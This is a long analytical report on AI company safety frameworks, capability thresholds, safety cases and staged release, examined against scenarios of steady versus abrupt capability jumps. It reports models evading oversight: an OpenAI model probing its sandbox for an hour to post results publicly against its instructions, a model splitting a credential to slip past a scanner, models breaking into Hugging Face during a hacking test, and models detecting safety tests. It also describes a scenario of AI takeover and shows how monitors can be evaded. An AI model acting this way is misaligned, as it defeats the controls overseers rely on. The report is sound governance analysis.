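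OpenAI no longer relies on fixed tests alone. It also monitors models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

### Tests built from real incidents

The internal model that OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 is an example of what fixed tests can miss. During an exercise in training a small language model efficiently, it was told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The exercise's public rules told participants to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those rules instead. OpenAI found that the model had spent an hour looking for a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted publicly, whereas earlier models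 had given up.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. A test that checked each action separately could have passed every step.

OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved better in real use. It also replayed a small set of the original situations with a new monitor watching the whole sequence of actions. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. Tests like these are realistic and harder to dismiss than invented ones because the situations really happened.

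But a company can write such a test only after something has gone wrong, so the method works only if early failures are small enough to survive. That is more likely in STEADY, where each model is only a little stronger than the last, than in JUMP. The tests also lose value if the company trains its models on the same incidents, because a model may learn those cases without becoming safer in general. In September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which tests it had written after training, and how one of them related to training and to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI added that finding no failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings.

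### Testing rules that work without smooth progress

Fixed testing intervals and safety margins work only if progress is fairly smooth, because they use the last model's score to estimate an upper limit on the next model's strength. A company can instead test every new model and keep everyone, including its own staff, from using it until the results are in. In JUMP, this rule catches the 16-hour model at month 8. The rule gives the company no time to prepare in advance, but the company can prepare after the test if it is willing to leave its best model unused in the meantime.

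The rule leaves released models further behind the newest ones when progress is fast. If the tests take a month, every model in FAST BUT EVEN is a doubling behind the newest one by the time anyone can use it. A company under pressure from competitors may start shortening the tests, which would increase the elicitation factor when the company most needs it to be low. Testing can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox during an internal evaluation. A company that expects jumps therefore has to secure the test environment for a much stronger model than the one it thinks it has trained.

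Companies can also write down a forecast before each test and treat a large surprise as itself a trigger. If a company expected a 4-hour model and got a 16-hour one, it should assume that its other tests and its safeguards are out of date, even if the model passed every test. The tests need to be hard enough to show how wrong the forecast was, but the forecast doesn't need to be accurate.

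## Company safety frameworks and what they do when a threshold is skipped

Many AI companies have published rules for what they will do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These *safety frameworks* consist largely of *if-then commitments*:

if a model reaches ability X, then safeguard Y must be in place before step Z

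A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has filters that reliably block such requests. The company doesn't have to predict when a model will gain this ability, and it pays for the filters only if one does. This suits anyone who cannot tell whether progress will be smooth, as long as the company detects the ability and builds the safeguard in time, and then keeps its promise even when doing so is expensive.

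### How late the safeguards would be

Suppose models become dangerous once they can do 16-hour tasks. The company tests every new model immediately and starts work on stronger safeguards when it finds one that can do 4-hour tasks. It needs one month to confirm the result and three more to build the safeguards.

| Case | First model at 4 hours or more | Safeguards ready | First 16-hour model | Timing of the safeguards |
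|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEADY | month 8 | month 12 | month 16 | 4 months early |
| FAST BUT EVEN | month 2 | month 6 | month 4 | 2 months late |
| JUMP | month 8 | month 12 | month 8 | 4 months late |

Late safeguards need not lead to disaster, because the company has promised to hold back step Z until they are ready, which in JUMP means month 12. An if-then commitment can therefore still work when a threshold is skipped, but how well depends on Z. If Z is public release, the company's staff could use the model for four months with safeguards designed for a 2-hour model. If Z is internal use, the model would go unused for those months. A promise to hold back training would come too late for this model, though it would delay the next one.

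A rule that covers only release can fail simply because progress is fast. In FAST BUT EVEN, a company that keeps training while it waits will have a 64-hour model by month 6, when it finishes its safeguards for 16-hour models. It can catch up only by slowing its training or building safeguards for much stronger models than it has.

Some thresholds are also hard to recognise after a model has crossed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and further acceleration is likely. METR's October estimate of a mostly AI-driven doubling at Anthropic puts the company almost exactly at this threshold, but the estimate is too uncertain to show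 whether the company has crossed it.

Anthropic changed this definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A jump from a new training method would not count as an AI-driven doubling, however large. The company would have to notice that the resulting model could replace its researchers.

### Whether the company will wait

A company that keeps the promise falls further behind when its competitors are moving faster. If it stops for two months while an equally good competitor carries on, the competitor's models end up 1.4 times as capable as its own, measured by task length, in STEADY and four times as capable in FAST BUT EVEN. The temptation to break the promise is therefore greatest when progress is fast.

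A jump might make it easier for a company to wait for its safeguards. If only one company has the 16-hour model in JUMP, and its competitors are following the old trend, it is eight months ahead of them. It could wait the full four months and still have half its lead. But companies keep their best models secret, so the leader may not know it is ahead, and its competitors may be close to the same discovery.

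Companies have kept some demanding promises and withdrawn others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen when it withdrew the promise.

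For two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and reported great cost and delays. This is better evidence of compliance than any written policy, though the pause followed a serious incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. The company's safety organisation is harder to judge from outside. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

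### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three best-known frameworks differ most in which step the company holds back. The table gives the main rules of each.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; AI in a position to sabotage important work; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | "Critical" levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research; lower "Tracked" levels in some fields |
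| When the company assesses models | Every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for significantly stronger or riskier models | With each frontier release | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and after later versions improve enough to matter |
| Step held back | None unconditionally | Release at High; development as well at Critical | Release; for AI research, also high-risk internal use |
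| If a model passes two levels at once | Anthropic assesses each threat separately | The Critical rules apply, even if the company has no plans for release | The conditions for both levels apply, though Google may not yet have chosen the safeguards |
| If competitors move ahead | The promise to delay can lapse | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under conditions | Google may count similar public models when judging the added risk |

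Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For automated research, for example, it recommends that a developer protect model weights against even well-resourced attackers and make a strong argument that nobody inside the company could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical development work, and systematic checks on how its models behave.

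Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would then match their level of protection before continuing.

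The promise about having a lead seems well suited to JUMP, where one company is eight months ahead. But Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. If two companies jump at about the same time and one has weak safeguards, neither promise applies. Anthropic would still strongly consider pausing, but it has not committed to it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a firmer rule. OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level it also needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so the rule covers internal use. An internal group of company leaders reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The Critical rule is awkward to apply when progress is abrupt, because OpenAI needs the stronger safeguards while it is developing the model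 but may learn how capable the model is only after much of the training.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses *alert thresholds*, which are meant to warn the company that a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Google may test more often or change the thresholds if faster progress makes its safety margin too small. But if a model passes an alert threshold and still seems far from the critical level, the response may be to update the threshold. Updating it makes sense in STEADY. After a jump, the company would be relying on its judgment of how far the model is from the critical level just after that judgment had failed.

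For weapons, hacking and manipulation, Google requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". It also requires adequate protection of the model weights before development continues. Google sometimes chooses the specific safeguards only when a model reaches a critical level, because it cannot always tell in advance what a stronger model will need. In JUMP, that means designing them after the 16-hour model exists. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels, which would help only as far as those safeguards work on a much stronger model.

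All three companies leave themselves room to respond to less careful competitors. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Such clauses make sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if one company released a model far above the trend with poor safeguards, several others could relax their rules at once, each correctly judging that its own model added little risk. The public would then have weaker protection from several companies just after a large jump in capabilities.

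### How the frameworks have changed since 2023

The first version of Anthropic's policy organised safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, similar to the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic had to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. This was enough if models advanced one level at a time, but a model that skipped a level could have reached one for which nobody had written tests.

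Anthropic dropped this duty in March 2025 because dangerous abilities do not naturally develop together. A model might be far past the danger level in hacking and well below it in biology. In 2026 Anthropic also stopped listing specific controls for future levels because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks what argument a developer would have to make to show that its system is safe.

Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024. The newest version added Tracked levels, which cover significant risks below the critical ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls these an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. OpenAI's 2025 revision added separate reports on how well safeguards work, so that its leaders would see evidence about the protections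 as well as the model.

Companies have generally moved from fixed requirements towards judgement. A fixed list of requirements can be useless after a jump in capabilities, because its writers did not foresee the new model. But a list is easy for outsiders to check, and staff can point to it when their managers want to go ahead. A company that relies on judgement needs people who are willing to stop a valuable project on uncertain evidence.

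### Acting before the danger is certain

A company can make an if-then commitment more cautious by acting when it cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, rather than waiting until it has shown that the model has one. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the company's weapons threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore switched on its third level of protection, ASL-3, which includes filters on dangerous requests, attempts by testers to defeat those filters, and stronger security.

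In December 2025, OpenAI went further and began planning as though every new model might reach the High level in hacking. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the improvement to continue.

The case for precaution is simple if the safeguards are cheap compared with the harm they prevent:

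switch on the safeguards if chance of danger × harm prevented > cost of the safeguards

If the safeguards cost 5 units and would prevent 100 units of harm, the company should use them whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. A company that waits until it is 90% sure a model is dangerous will leave many dangerous ones unprotected. After a large surprise, few people could honestly put the chance below 5%, so a company following a precautionary rule would turn on the safeguards immediately.

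In JUMP, precaution saves the month the company would have spent confirming the result, but the safeguards still take three months to build. Precaution works much better if the safeguards already exist. Anthropic had spent a long time preparing the safeguards for its third level before using them.

The safeguards also have drawbacks when the model is harmless. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The system may also stop legitimate customers' work by mistake. A company can bear this for a few models, but if it can never rule out that a model has reached the threshold, the precaution becomes permanent. That may well be right for High-level hacking, but the company can then no longer use the High threshold to decide when to do more,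 and needs another threshold above it.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI first treated a released model as High in hacking ability in February 2026. By August, it had announced that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

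OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might meet the threshold. It extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra with software tools and required its strictest security for work involving the model. On September 1 it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in the part of a web browser that runs programs. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

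In another assessment, Astra built an attack that let it run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are much stronger grounds than a high test score, because Astra did what the threshold describes. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

OpenAI applied stricter rules 25 days earlier by taking the precautionary step than it would have by waiting for certainty. The framework was therefore useful even though OpenAI did not know Astra's level when training began. With a larger jump in capability, the model might have been dangerous for weeks before any result raised concern.

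OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try many times. Real attempts are not independent, but if they were, and each had an 8.5% chance of working, at least one of 20 would succeed about 83% of the time. OpenAI also has other safeguards, including filters outside the model and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

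To test whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative, OpenAI gave it very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to break in in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, though a model that recognised the test might behave the same way.

OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, measured the model, built the safeguards, judged them adequate and went ahead. It published much of its evidence, so outsiders can dispute the decision, but only after OpenAI has made it.

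The Hugging Face break-in involved only models weaker than Astra. No OpenAI model before Astra had a Critical rating, so the framework's strictest rules for development did not apply to those models. OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

The Critical threshold was too high to be the starting point for internal safeguards. OpenAI accepted in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

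### Safety cases for training runs

A capability threshold requires a company to act only once someone has found evidence of danger, whereas a *safety case* requires the company to make a convincing argument that the next step is safe enough before taking it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Airlines and nuclear power companies already use such reports. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context, so a safety case for a model that chats with customers would not cover the same model running a laboratory.

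On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that apply this idea to training. The guidelines call for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that aircraft and reactors do not have.

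*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes the procedure. The documents have to cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone else on the team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the people running the training have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

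Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time. The company must have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

This last rule is the most useful one for jumps. For example, a safety case for continuing a training run might assume that the model cannot do tasks longer than four hours, and include evidence that the sandbox and monitoring worked on a model of that strength. If a checkpoint reaches 16 hours, the assumption is false, and nobody knows whether the safeguards work on the new model. The company should stop the run, even if the model has not crossed any threshold on the company's list. A safety case can therefore deal with dangers that nobody thought to list, provided the company writes down its assumptions and keeps checking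 them.

Writing the replacement is much harder. Anthropic expects that early arguments that the risk of sabotage is low may rest mainly on what models cannot do. Later arguments will also need evidence that models don't tend to deceive people, that staff would notice sabotage, and that no model has enough access to cause irreversible harm. In STEADY, a company has months to move from the simple argument to the complicated one. In JUMP, the simple argument is reasonable for the 2-hour model but false for the next model, and the company may not have written the complicated one yet.

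Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers of safety cases would have to rely on unprincipled judgements. With so much money at stake, Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, and the company would then carry on as before with the reviewers' approval.

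Westover also objects to using safety cases only to block release. Thieves could still steal a company's discoveries, and the company might wait too long to stop. Companies would also have a reason to keep more models internal, leaving the public less aware of what AI can do. Westover would rather slow AI research immediately than wait for a mature science of risk assessment.

OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the objection about timing, since they apply before and during training, but not the objection about judgement, because every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI. The dissent report and individual vetoes make it easier for one worried person to stop a run, but that person also depends on the company's success. The best evidence that the vetoes work would be a published example of a leader vetoing a valuable run when nothing had yet gone wrong.

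When capabilities jump abruptly, a safety case still seems better than a fixed threshold, because it requires the company to stop if it no longer understands its model. The company should also keep some thresholds as minimum requirements that no argument can override. Otherwise, a persuasive team could convince it to disregard a disqualifying result.

### Where the laws apply

According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all built on the companies' frameworks. Under SB 53, companies write their own risk frameworks and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence for later policy and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

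Many of the duties begin at release. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In FAST BUT EVEN, a model's task length could grow eightfold between two summaries. The RAISE Act similarly relies on published safety frameworks and on reports of serious incidents, which companies file only after something has gone wrong.

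The EU AI Act's main duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the European market. A company must notify the European Commission earlier if its training run is large enough, but computing power is a poor guide to a jump in capability that comes from a better method. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU law, covers models that outsiders can use but only some internal ones.

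The US executive order of June 2026 is also tied to release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), it called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before they are released. If the company in JUMP used its 16-hour model internally for a year and then released it at month 20, the government might first examine it at month 19. A rule triggered by the first internal use would apply from month 8.

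## Gradual public release and the gap between internal and public models

*Iterative deployment* means releasing models often and using what people do with each one to make the next one safer. *Staged release* means giving access to a single model in steps, from a few trusted users to everyone. A company can do either without the other. It could give everyone a new model each month, or build one model every three years and spend a year widening access to it. Iterative deployment works only if there is a series of similar models to learn from, while staged release works with a single model as long as the company can control who uses it.

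OpenAI made iterative deployment part of its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition gives people time to adapt and governments time to regulate, and that releasing weaker versions first helps avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if the harm from release, such as helping malicious users, began to outweigh the good.

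### OpenAI's two worlds

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI linked gradual public release to its forecast of AI progress. It had once imagined AGI as a single moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that "discontinuous world", all a developer can do is practise for the moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expected a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing models helps safety.

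Besides continuity, that conclusion requires the next model to be similar enough for the lessons to carry over, the company to have time to apply them, and any harm along the way to be small enough to recover from. All three conditions are plausible in STEADY. In FAST BUT EVEN, the models are similar, but the company has only a month to learn from each. In JUMP, the company may learn little about the 16-hour model from its experience with the 2-hour one. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

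*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes two outside critics. Robert Trager, co-director of an AI governance programme at Oxford, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be that similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, warned that gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone had fully dealt with them.

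In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the more basic objection that progress can follow the past trend and still be dangerous. The researcher suspected that OpenAI was using "continuous" to mean slow and gradual. But OpenAI expected AI to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, and centuries of change in a few years are hard to reconcile with slow, gradual progress.

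OpenAI said only that the transformation would start within a few years, so the objection slightly overstates the speed OpenAI forecast. Its main point still holds, as FAST BUT EVEN shows, though continuous progress at least lets a company see its safeguards fail on weaker models first.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI has cited its handling of GPT-2, a language model from February 2019, as an example of caution suited to a world where AI progress is discontinuous. It held back the full model because it feared misuse, and gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration. Many AI researchers thought the fear was exaggerated, and some called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version and, months after that, the full model. GPT-2 could write only a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, so the critics seem to have been right that the danger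 was exaggerated.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputes this account of the company's reasons. He says that OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, and that none of this depended on assuming AGI would arrive suddenly. In his view, the release already followed the approach that OpenAI now presents as a change of mind.

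Brundage's version matters for policy because it justifies caution without predicting a jump in capabilities. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 to see how people would use it, which is sensible whether progress is smooth or abrupt. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't show the staging was a mistake, just as a clear test result doesn't show that a patient should have skipped the test. The staging did delay wider access by several months, and a company that does this for every model has to weigh that delay each time.

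Brundage also worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That rule would be especially bad after a jump in capabilities, when there is the least evidence about the new model.

### The case against delaying only public release

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks many efforts to make AI safer delay the wrong step, public release. In *Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes, mid-2026), he argued that nobody should delay a release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

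Lifland imagines a loop in which a company uses a new AI internally to help build a stronger one, then releases the stronger one to the public. If the released AI is both able and inclined to take over the world, it does. If not, the company uses it internally to build the next one. Although the catastrophe happens after a public release, safety checks at that point may come too late, because the AI that did the research has already shaped the goals of the AI that the company releases. By the time someone tests the dangerous model, it may be able to fake good behaviour or win the political argument over its own release, and thieves may already have copied its weights.

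In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI called Agent-4 takes over the company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. Company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5 by that December, years before one of its descendants kills anyone, so a release test in 2030 would come much too late.

Delaying public release also has drawbacks. If the public has only old models, voters and officials may not realise what AI can do until they suddenly encounter a much stronger one. Meanwhile, a few people inside one company have the best AI to themselves. Outside researchers can't study it, and nobody else can use it to coordinate or to do safety research. Lifland guesses that giving access to a limited group of partners misses most of the benefits of public release. He is also wary of laws that could delay release, such as California's SB 53.

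#### Misuse and time for defenders

One objection to public release is that criminals can use the model. Lifland thought the risk of a catastrophe from models at the level of Claude Mythos was quite low, but he expects real trade-offs with stronger ones. He thinks delaying release helps prevent misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably bad in the long run. If the worst dangers come from technology that later AI invents, how well society handles the whole transition will matter more than a few months of extra protection.

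A company could instead keep its public models permanently well behind its best internal ones, so that trusted defenders always have stronger tools than attackers. Lifland takes this strategy seriously, but notes that it would be expensive and require discipline. The strategy also depends on the company never having to close the gap quickly. If public models later improved suddenly, people would be less prepared than if they had encountered the new abilities one at a time.

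The right release policy may differ by field. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but a company can make its models refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders. In hacking, defenders and attackers make much the same request, which is to list the flaws in a piece of software.

#### Help to rivals

A public model also helps competitors. They can use it for their own research or train their models to imitate its answers, which brings powerful AI sooner and shrinks the leader's lead. Lifland thinks this is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but he guesses that the benefits outweigh it. A company could block the use of its public models for frontier AI research, and he notes that Anthropic has begun trying to do this.

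He also allows that delaying a release might be a useful first step towards delaying development. He calls his recommendation tentative and says he could easily change his mind.

Lifland's argument about timing is convincing, because a release test cannot undo what a model has already done inside the company. This matters more as AI does more of the research. The argument is much less decisive for a model whose main danger is that customers will use it to attack hospitals. Its strength therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from the company's own use and how much from everyone else's. Serious attacks carried out with public models would support delaying public release, while evidence that an internal model had sabotaged research or training would strongly support Lifland's view.

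### How large the gap is

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on an index of general capability. Brinton used a chart in METR's report on Anthropic that shows when the company's staff and the public each got access to new models.

Another post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, gives Anthropic's earlier rate of progress as 15.5 points a year, or 28.8 measured from the release of Claude Opus 4.5. If both posts use the same version of the index, the average gap equals about four months of progress at the lower rate and two months at the higher one, which is a real gap but far smaller than a secret superintelligence would imply.

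The gap may have grown since. According to Mills, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described recent breakthroughs that had shocked researchers, and models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The public has already seen some of these abilities, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

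In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to widen by default. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance research, such as building filters, arranging secure hosting with cloud companies and dealing with lawyers. A company racing to automate research has less and less reason to do this work. It may also fear that each release will provoke a public backlash over jobs. Even if the delay stays the same, it covers more progress when progress is faster. A three-month delay leaves the public 1.7 times behind in STEADY and eight times behind in FAST BUT EVEN.

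Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is certainly too dangerous to use for building its successor. He thinks the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with AI research.

Poor monitoring is usually a reason to avoid internal use of a model as well as release. A company that can't tell when its model is helping a customer make a weapon probably can't tell when the model is tampering with training data either. Malicious users are less of a concern internally, because a model that criminals can trick into writing attacks may still be fairly safe with a small, vetted staff. A company could therefore honestly consider such a model fit for internal use but unfit for release.

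Internal use is not a safe default. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, said companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally. If this is still true, a company that delays a release because of doubts about the model may be using it internally with less protection than its customers would have had.

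### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos, the clearest recent case of staged release, began with a jump in capability. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February 2026. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the company's capability index, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6. That 8-point gain took two months. At the previous rate of progress it would have taken around six, so the model arrived about four months ahead of the trend.

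On 7 April, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and intended to test new safeguards on a weaker Claude Opus model first. This plan combines staged release with iterative deployment, because experience with the weaker model would help protect the stronger one.

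On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week or so later, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and restricted the more powerful Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners (The Tech Outlook, *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). This public release came about three and a half months after Mythos was first used internally, which is nearly the time task length takes to double at today's pace. Lifland thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

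#### What defenders gained

Companies that could fix their own software gained the most. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'.

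The results for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, are much weaker. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds to each project's maintainers and counts how many they fix. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) has published more recent ones.

| Date | Flaws reported | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
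|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The two rows are not perfectly comparable because by November Anthropic no longer counted many duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Even so, almost seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed only about one reported flaw in eight. Finding flaws has become easy, but people still have to check them, write the fixes and get users to install them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

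In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the small number of fixes odd and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without releasing details. After five months, Patrick Garrity (2026) checked the published records for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. The dashboard counted 421 fixes at the time, whereas the detailed records listed 202. Slow record-keeping may explain some of this, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but the headline numbers exceed what outsiders can confirm.

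A weaker but more widely available model was also surprisingly useful to defenders. Within three weeks of Anthropic releasing a security tool to its business customers, those customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These were probably easier to find than the ones that needed Mythos, and companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can. But the figure supports Lifland's point that a broad release brings in more defenders.

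Glasswing therefore shows that a head start can be valuable to large organisations with their own security teams, but not that a couple of months is enough to protect everyone who depends on open-source software. Measuring the benefit properly would require counting how many of the fixed flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used, which nobody has done.

Anthropic later made limited access a permanent scheme. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer blocks on hacking requests than ordinary customers face. Glasswing members moved to one of these levels. *Trusted access* lets a company keep strict safeguards for the public without taking the tools away from defenders, though it relies on the company to judge who is trustworthy.

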